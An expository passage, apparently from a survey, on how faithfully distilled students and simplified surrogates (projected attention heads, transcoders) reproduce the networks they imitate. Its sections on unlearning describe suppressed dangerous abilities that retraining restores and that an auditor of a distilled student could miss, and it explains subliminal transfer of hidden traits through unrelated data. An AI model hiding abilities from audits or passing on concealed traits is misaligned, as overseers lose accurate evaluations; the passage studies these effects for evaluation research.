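Researchers can have the teacher score the student's text instead of comparing separate answers from the two models. The teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives a probability for the student's next token. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, examined these scores on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. The student was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion. Ma counted a token as close if the teacher's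 probability for it was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's.

Close tokens in wrong answers made up 67.8% of all tokens. Tokens were close almost as often in wrong answers (92%) as in right ones (94%). The teacher often couldn't solve these problems either, so Ma repeated the test on problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student then answered 87% correctly, but about 93% of the tokens in its wrong answers were still close.

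This is probably because an early mistake in an answer changes which continuations make sense. Once the student has written that 7 × 8 is 54, the teacher may assign high probability to the steps that follow, even though it would never have made the error. Ma's measurements show that a student can score high per token and still fail where its teacher succeeds, but they were taken before the distillation step, so they don't measure how faithful a distilled student is.

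Whole-task scores are limited in a different way, because they cover only the behaviour that the task rewards. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that a student can keep its teacher's task performance while becoming less truthful or less ethical. They suggest that the text used for distillation contains few examples of truthful or ethical behaviour, and that a small student prioritises the most common patterns. But they report no scores for the teachers, so their experiments don't measure how much distillation changed this behaviour.

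Their results do show that ordinary scores are a poor guide to these properties. They tested students of GPT-2, an older language model, for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They also scored how strongly each student favoured true answers over common misconceptions. Lower is better in both columns:

| Student's parameters | Perplexity | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 26.5 | 6.55 |
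| 340 million | 19.2 | 5.71 |
| 760 million | 16.5 | 6.29 |

The largest student predicted text best but was less truthful than the middle one. Shubham and colleagues then adjusted the students using a small set of good and bad answers. This improved the largest student's score on an ethics test by up to 8.6% and worsened its perplexity by at most 1.3%, so perplexity alone would barely have revealed the change.

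### Habits of distilled agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to complete tasks, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. Two agents can complete the same task through different steps, so their success rates don't capture all the differences in their behavior.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents, including one that its developers had trained on the recorded work of another. The teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student was SWE-agent-LM-32B, built on an open model from the Qwen family. Oderinwale counted how often each agent performed each kind of action or short sequence of actions. She measured the difference between two agents' frequencies, p and q, with Jensen–Shannon divergence:

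$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this measure is 0 when two agents' action frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which agent comes first and is never infinite.

The teacher and student had a divergence of 0.25, compared with an average of 0.52 for models from different generations of the same family and 0.53 for a single model running in two different scaffolds (the software that gives it tools and instructions). The teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and then immediately running a test. The student used all of its teacher's kinds of action but relied more heavily on some of them, and it was one of the two agents that a classifier identified most easily from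 their actions alone.

It is hard to say how much of the similarity came from distillation, because only one pair of agents was compared and both ran in the same scaffold, which by itself makes agents more alike. A comparison with the Qwen model before distillation would have separated the effect of distillation from that of the scaffold.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, made that kind of comparison on customer-service tasks. Some actions in these tasks are compulsory, since an agent can't cancel a flight without calling the cancellation tool. Others are habits, such as looking up the booking first. The researchers treated a tool as compulsory if every model that completed the task had used it, and they left compulsory tools out when comparing two models' tool choices. They averaged the agreement on optional tools with the similarity of two other kinds of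 habit, such as checking a change after making it and reusing the output of earlier steps.

They then trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 200 recorded tasks by Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a control, they measured its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had played no part in the training:

| Measure | Compared with | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Teacher | 0.59 | 0.72 |
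| Habits | Control model | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| All actions | Teacher | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| All actions | Control model | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Across all actions, the student became more like both its teacher and the control, probably because it had become better at the tasks. But its habits became more like the teacher's and less like the control's, which is good evidence that distillation passes on ways of working that the task doesn't require.

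The student was still far from a copy of its teacher. In a separate comparison by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 on the same measure of habits, so these two models from different companies were more alike than the student and its teacher.

### Abilities that stay latent in the teacher

A student learns from what its teacher does, so it may not acquire abilities that the teacher has but doesn't display. Models often have such hidden abilities after unlearning, which is additional training meant to remove something, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Unlearning usually only suppresses the ability, and a few steps of further training can bring it back.

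Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that matching outputs does not settle whether a hidden ability is present. Their experiment went as follows:

1. They trained one language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an identical one on the English alone. The English-only model served as the teacher.
2. They distilled the teacher into two students. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights.
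3. They continued until both students' outputs matched the teacher's almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.
4. They trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps and recorded how quickly each one learned it.

The student that started as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the teacher's pace. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the hidden ability was multiplication and division. The two students therefore differed internally, even though their answers nearly matched the teacher's and each other's.

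They then used bilingual models, after unlearning, as teachers for students with random starting weights. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. A company that wants to remove a dangerous ability can therefore distill its model after unlearning. But an auditor who tested the student in place of the teacher would have reason to think the ability was gone, even though anyone with access to the teacher's weights could quickly restore it.

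How much a student keeps from its teacher depends on the student's starting weights. Lee and colleagues also started some students as damaged copies of their teachers, shrinking the teachers' weights and adding random noise. More damage made the hidden ability harder to restore, but the student then needed more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model.

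These results fit the ResNet-20 experiments, in which only students that started near their teacher's weights matched its answers. Starting near those weights helps a student copy the teacher's visible behaviour, but it can also leave hidden abilities in place.

### Traits that the training text does not show

Distillation can also transfer a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train the student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", and it may start its replies with "Purrfect!"

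Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in Gemma 3, a small model from Google.

A short calculation shows how unrelated data could carry a trait when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose both begin at θ<sub>0</sub>, and a small training step Δ gives the teacher its trait. On an input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small step s to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. For a step size η,

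$$s = \eta\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot s = \eta\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's, and it points at least partly in the same direction if the two models' outputs differ on any of the inputs. This holds for any inputs, even lists of numbers. If the teacher's step was in the direction that increases the trait fastest, the student's step will also increase the trait or leave it unchanged.

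The argument fails if the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's. Changes to the student's weights then affect its outputs differently, so the training step that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's may have nothing to do with cats.

The calculation applies only to small steps and gives the direction of the change but not its size. A teacher that has trained for a long time has moved far from its starting weights, which may be why sharing those starting weights did not improve the ResNet-20 students' agreement with their teacher. In the cat experiment, the trait comes from a prompt rather than a change to the teacher's weights, so the calculation applies only by analogy.

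Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the transfer depends on the student's training method as well as its training data. The paper's experiments cover only models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models. The explanation is therefore hardest to check for the GPT models, in which the effect was reliable.

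## Do simplified internal representations predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Decision trees and most student models learn what a network does from its outputs. A surrogate made by simplifying the network's internals keeps nearly all of the original network, so it might stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs too. Friedman and colleagues tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in current language models. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how closely the altered network matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

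### Keys, queries and attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

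The score q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> is large when the query and the key are long and point in similar directions. The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by a<sub>ij</sub>. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position contributes to the output, and the values determine what it contributes.

To explain a head, researchers try to work out which features its queries and keys encode. This is hard with dozens of dimensions, so they simplify. Friedman and colleagues tested three ways of doing so:

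- Projection: run 1,000 training sequences through the network, find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys (the leading singular vectors), and discard everything outside those directions.
- Clustering: group the queries and keys from the same sequences, and replace each new one with the nearest cluster's centre.
- One-hot attention: give all the weight to the highest-scoring key and none to the others.

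The first two depend on the sequences used to fit them, while one-hot attention uses no data at all.

### The bracket task

The main experiment used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. The type of an opening bracket is unpredictable, but a closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues scored only predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

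A short string with three types shows what the network must keep track of. The depth at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | ( | ) | { | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the eighth bracket is a closing one. The depth is now 3, so its partner is the most recent opening bracket at depth 3. That is the curly bracket at position 5, so the answer is "}". The round bracket at position 3 also has depth 3, but it is already closed. A network that confused depth 3 with depth 1 would pick the bracket at position 1 and answer ")".

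The researchers trained networks with two layers, one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional vectors on 200,000 strings. The networks' internals resembled a solution that other researchers had written by hand. The first head spreads its attention widely, which lets the network work out the depth at each position. The second head then uses the depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second head, and tested it on strings that differed from the training data in known ways:

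| Test strings | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Bracket types, in a pattern of opening and closing that occurred in training | 100% |
| Unseen structure | The pattern itself, with at most 10 levels | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | About 75% |

They measured fidelity by agreement on the predicted bracket and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and simplified attention weights. The divergence can reveal a change inside the network even when the prediction stays the same.

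### Simplified networks on new brackets

A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who relied on either simplified version would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

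One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, by being slightly more accurate than the original network on deeper strings. It was faithful on both seen and unseen structures. The original head sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but still produced a wrong answer, because it also gave weight to other brackets. If the right bracket's score is 4 points above every other bracket's, it gets 85% of the weight when there are 10 others, but only 35% when there are 100. One-hot attention would give it 100% in both cases, removing this weakness of the original network.

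One of the leading directions separates odd depths from even ones. At familiar depths, both the original network and a version projected onto eight dimensions tended to err by attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, so the simplified network reproduced these mistakes fairly well. Beyond depth 10, however, it made different mistakes from the original, and it performed poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

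The gap between seen and unseen structures is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than it appears. Long strings almost never share a structure, so the seen structures are all short, with at most 30 brackets. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample from the same source as the training data, which makes it in-distribution by the definition used here. Almost all of its strings had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for the long unseen structures. The gap therefore shows that a surrogate can look perfect on short, familiar structures and be much less faithful on typical inputs. This objection doesn't apply to the strings with deeper nesting, which are a real change of distribution.

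### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. They projected the queries and keys of one head at a time and measured agreement on characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

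Across all characters, agreement did not visibly differ between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the network relies less on tracking depth. Their results for closing brackets alone support this explanation, since agreement was lower at greater depths and the gap grew somewhat when they randomly reassigned the bracket types and added more types.

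The size of the gap depended heavily on the type of character. Gaps were small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from the preceding few characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. To predict a repeated name, the network has to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. One attention head seemed to do much of this copying. When the researchers cut its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

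Agreement was lower overall on characters that the original network got wrong, although the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller for these characters. The main results exclude them, so they overstate how well the simplified networks would reveal the original's mistakes.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce fidelity. In a further experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. One test used the verb "jump" in combinations, although the networks had seen it only on its own in training. Fidelity didn't visibly drop. Earlier work had found that networks that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so their internal vectors for the new combinations probably resembled ones from training. On a test with longer command sequences, fidelity was slightly but consistently lower.

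### Why fidelity drops

The simplest explanation is that researchers fit the simplification to the wrong data. Directions and clusters calculated from strings nested at most 10 levels deep may miss directions that the network uses only at greater depths. In plots of the queries and keys, deeper brackets appeared roughly where expected, but closer together than the familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the network separates them along further directions that the projection discards. If so, including deeper strings in the sample should help.

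A simplification may fail even when its sample covers the relevant inputs, because projection keeps the directions with the most variance and the network may depend on others. If P is the projection onto the directions kept, then every attention score splits into two parts:

$$q \cdot k = (Pq)\cdot(Pk) + (q - Pq)\cdot(k - Pk)$$

The simplified network computes only the first part. Whether that matters depends on how close the competition between keys is, as an invented example shows:

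| | Directions kept | Directions dropped | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar string, right bracket | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Familiar string, wrong bracket | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Unfamiliar string, right bracket | 6.8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Unfamiliar string, wrong bracket | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

The dropped part is the same size in both strings. In the familiar string, the correct bracket still scores highest by a wide margin without it. In the unfamiliar string, the original network predicts the correct bracket, but the simplified network predicts the wrong one.

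A network can put a feature it needs into directions with little variance when that feature is hard to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one entry, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other entries is odd or even. Both were equally important to the task, and the networks reported both perfectly on new lists. Yet the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature for only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one.

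This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more variance. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. The rest of the difference seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in many ways. A network can mix several of them, which spreads the feature thinly over many directions.

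Features that are rare in the training data tend to account for less variance, and ordinary tests are least likely to check them. Suppose a feature with two possible values alone determines the original network's answer, and it has the same value in 99% of familiar inputs. A simplified network that has lost the feature, and always acts as if it had that value, agrees with the original on 99% of familiar inputs but on only half of the inputs in a new setting where both values are equally common.

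The later paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the warning to other analyses that treat variance as a sign of importance. One common method compares two networks by checking whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

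### Larger models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues call for tests on large language models. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison at that scale, but later work has tested parts of the explanation.

*Don't Read Everything* (2026) examined the keys of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on a text with one unusual sentence hidden among about 120 filler sentences. In every layer, the 16 highest-variance directions captured less of the hidden sentence's keys than of the filler's. This fits the result for the copying head, since a model needs those keys to retrieve the sentence. But one unusual sentence among 120 contributes little to the variance, so some difference was almost inevitable. The measurement also doesn't show whether removing the other directions would change the model's answers.

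Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did remove directions, from the vectors that pass between the layers of GPT-2. The table shows the effect on perplexity, where lower is better:

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

These tests used the same kind of text that was used to find the directions, so keeping most of the variance did not guarantee fidelity even on familiar inputs. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. But Salfati also found that sensitivity was about equal in every direction, so by this formula the high-variance directions should be the most important. The experiment is good evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance, but the formula doesn't explain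 why.

Something similar may hold for a network's weights. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found that the smallest singular values of a language model's weight matrices can look unimportant before the model is trained further on a specific task, but removing them afterwards did significant damage.

Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, but explaining a whole behaviour usually involves many components. They expected that simplifying several at once might widen the gaps, and Salfati's results suggest how. Replacing the last block of layers in Mistral 7B with a linear formula raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. The errors added up, and each replacement also changed the inputs to the next block, so formulas fitted to the original network's activity no longer applied. Simplifying one part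 of a network can therefore expose later parts to unfamiliar inputs.

### Would broader data close the gap?

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied whole circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They used GPT-2, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). To test a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, with 1 meaning all and 0 meaning none.

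One study found circuits for one version of a task and tested them on another version. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did each version's circuit also work on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

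The models could perform these tasks with reasonable accuracy, so the new versions were unfamiliar to the circuit but not necessarily to the model. The drop therefore most likely came from the choice of data used to find the circuit. Broader data helped in a related test on Llama. Circuits for addition and for the box task failed on each other's questions, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the specialised circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, slightly better than the specialised circuit's 0.60.

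This supports the reply that a wider sample can close a fidelity gap. But the mixed circuit combines components from two different mechanisms, and researchers cannot tell this from its high scores. They also have to know which inputs to include. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports a related difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The faithfulness of those trained on web text varied from one dataset to another.

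Networks sometimes follow a different rule on unfamiliar inputs, and testing them on familiar data may not reveal this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The unfamiliar strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but bad nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few classified strings by the first bracket alone. Those few can't have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the badly formed ones.

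### Predictions that survived a shift

Li and colleagues used networks' processing of familiar bracket strings to predict much of their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. The researchers needed hundreds of similar networks to establish this link, and nobody has that many similar large language models.

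The same experiment casts doubt on the common practice of checking explanations by disabling components. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may therefore matter a lot on unfamiliar ones.

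The strongest evidence that internal features can remain informative comes from a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether its answers would be right on altered prompts. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Their best method works in three steps:

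1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the model's activity that carries a key fact, such as whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on an altered prompt and copy that part of its activity into runs on familiar prompts.
3. If the model then gives the answers that the copied fact implies, predict that its answer to the altered prompt is right.

The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained on its activity at the last token of the prompt. The figures are AUROC scores for ranking right answers above wrong ones, so 0.5 is guessing:

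| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Classifier | Copying method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Price ranges, in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The copying method performed best on 8 of 10 altered tasks. Its advantage was smallest on tasks where researchers knew least about how the model solves them, such as multiple-choice questions on mixed subjects.

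These results are compatible with the fidelity gaps. Huang and colleagues selected features by their effect on the answer, while projection selects directions by their variance. Their method also requires running the full model on each altered prompt, and it predicts only whether the answer is right, whereas a surrogate that could replace the network would have to predict the answer itself.

### Controlled shifts

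*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis and test it on inputs other than those that suggested it. It recommends controlled shifts, which preserve the mechanism the interpretation describes but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. More deeply nested brackets are a good example, because the matching rule stays the same but familiarity with particular depths no longer helps. A new programming language is a less controlled test because vocabulary, layout and syntax all change at once, so any of them could cause a drop in fidelity.

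Guarantees based on ordinary test data can't replace tests on unfamiliar inputs. For example, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a limit on a language model's average prediction error from a version simplified with a sparse autoencoder, but the limit holds only for new text from the same source as the test data.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition that uses controlled shifts. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and judge whether the model would also solve altered versions. In one geometry problem, the organisers vary a triangle's side lengths and recompute the correct answer with a short program. The method of solution stays the same, so a model that fails on the new lengths was probably relying on something other than that method.

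The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, in a task where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used the model's internal activity at the last input token was right about 58% of the time (±7.5 points). One that used signs of confidence during the model's reasoning was right about 69% of the time (±10 points).

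## How faithful are sparse replacement models of large networks?

Projection and clustering simplify the vectors inside attention heads, but a transformer also contains MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the vector at each position separately. An MLP layer has thousands of units, called neurons, and is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers replace MLP layers with transcoders, which have more units, each active less often and usually easier to label. In published tests, the resulting model's agreement with the original network ranges from 50% to an exact match. Much of that variation comes from how researchers run the replacement and which prompts they test.

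### Training a transcoder

A transcoder imitates a single layer, much as a student imitates a teacher. Its units are called features, though they are not input features such as income or age. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text, and record the MLP layer's input x and output y at each token.
2. Compute an activation for every feature from x, and set it to zero unless it is high enough. This gives a list a = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>), where σ does the zeroing.
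3. Multiply each feature's activation a<sub>i</sub> by that feature's own output vector d<sub>i</sub>, and add up the results (plus a constant) to get ŷ, the transcoder's estimate of y.
4. Adjust all these constants and vectors to reduce the loss:

$$L = \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ. A feature therefore tends to stay active on a token only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A feature that matters on one token in a million barely affects the average loss, and since a transcoder has a limited number of features, it will often lack one for something so rare.

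Ameisen and colleagues used a variation, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. These are the results for the largest of each:

| Original network | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error (normalised) |
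|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

### Running the replacement without corrections

Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the MLP layers' outputs with the transcoders' outputs and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls this the full replacement model, to distinguish it from the local one, which includes corrections.

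Ameisen and colleagues found that the full replacement model of the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were random passages on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would have agreed more often, so the replacement would probably match the original on more than half of the tokens in ordinary text.

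Because the researchers selected only correct predictions, the 50% figure does not measure whether the replacement repeats the original's mistakes. An unrelated language model would also have matched the original on some of these prompts.

### How errors accumulate

Small errors in individual layers can produce a large error overall. Each MLP layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers take that vector as their input. Suppose a network has 32 MLP layers, and each substitute adds an error 5% as long as the running vector. If the errors are independent, they point in unrelated directions and their squares add:

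$$\text{total error} = 5\% \times \sqrt{32} \approx 28\%$$

If they all pointed in the same direction, the total would be 160%.

This calculation assumes that errors pass through later layers unchanged. If each layer instead multiplies the existing error by a factor g, the total is

$$5\% \times \sqrt{1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{62}}$$

With g = 0.9, the errors shrink as they pass through the layers and the total is only 11%, but with g = 1.1 the total is 230%, more than twice the length of the vector itself. A 10% change in how much layers shrink or amplify errors therefore affects the total far more than a modest improvement in each transcoder.

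Transcoders also receive different inputs in use than in training. Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs on inputs from the original network, but in the full replacement model each transcoder receives inputs that earlier substitutes have altered. Later transcoders can therefore receive unfamiliar inputs even on an ordinary prompt, as happened when Salfati replaced several blocks of Mistral 7B in sequence.

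### Error terms

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original network on it and record what the transcoder misses at every layer and position. If x<sub>0</sub> is a layer's input on that prompt and T is the transcoder, the error term is

$$\varepsilon = \text{MLP}(x_0) - T(x_0)$$

The local replacement model replaces the MLP layer with T(x) + ε. On the prompt, x is x<sub>0</sub>, so the sum equals the original layer's output and the final answer matches the original model's exactly.

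That match is not evidence of fidelity, because it would occur with any transcoder. If a transcoder always output zero, its error term would equal the layer's whole output, and the local replacement model would match just as well.

An invented example with one number in place of a vector shows what the error term does and doesn't fix. The layer computes x², the transcoder computes 3x, and the prompt gives an input of 2, so the error term is 4 − 6 = −2:

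| Input | Original layer | Transcoder alone | Transcoder with error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the prompt) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.1 | 4.41 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The error term corrects the transcoder's output at an input of 2 but not its slope, which is 3 where the layer's is 4. At an input of 3, the transcoder's output is already correct, and adding the same error term makes it wrong. Researchers have to remove the error terms or change the input to find out whether a transcoder behaves like its layer.

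The size of the error terms is informative, unlike the match. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on this answer back to the words of the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which are unexplained. The figure was 37% with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer.

Error terms can account for almost all of the activity on unusual inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal, even though the local replacement model reproduced the output exactly.

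### Reading a circuit

Researchers use the local replacement model to find circuits. Ameisen and colleagues do it in these steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt, and record its attention weights, the factors it uses to rescale its vectors, the features' activations and the error terms.
2. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed. Each feature's activation, before the zeroing step, is then a sum of separate contributions from the prompt's words, earlier features and error terms.
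3. Starting from the predicted token, work backwards to find the contributions to it, then the contributions to those, and so on.
4. Discard the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of them and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group and label the features that remain, then strengthen or suppress them in the original network to see whether it responds as the circuit predicts.

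The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection through the fixed attention layers. For example, a model given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" completes the acronym with "DAG". In the circuit, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these activate a feature that promotes "DAG".

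Fixing the attention weights makes the sums exact, but it leaves out how the network computed those weights. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The circuit linked this answer to features active around option B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

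### Agreement on short prompts

The highest agreement reported in 2026 comes from a small test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen models handle three agent-memory tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether each fact should change what is stored, and answering questions from the stored facts. For each task, the study used 50 prompts and compared the original model's top next token with the replacement model's at a single position. The two agreed 98.7% of the time for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 97.3% to 98.7% for the larger ones.

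Agreement on 98.7% of 150 prompts means two disagreements, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be 4% or more. Each prompt also stopped partway through a fixed answer format, where few continuations make sense. In the second task, the model had only four operations to choose from. Outputs on these prompts are probably much easier to match than those on the uncertain tokens in Anthropic's test.

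In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found a circuit for managing memories but none for extracting or using facts, and they cited the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. This argument works only if they measured agreement without error terms. Their circuits include error terms, and they don't say whether the agreement test did too. If it did, even a useless transcoder would have matched the original model, apart from rounding errors.

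### Adapters for a reasoning model

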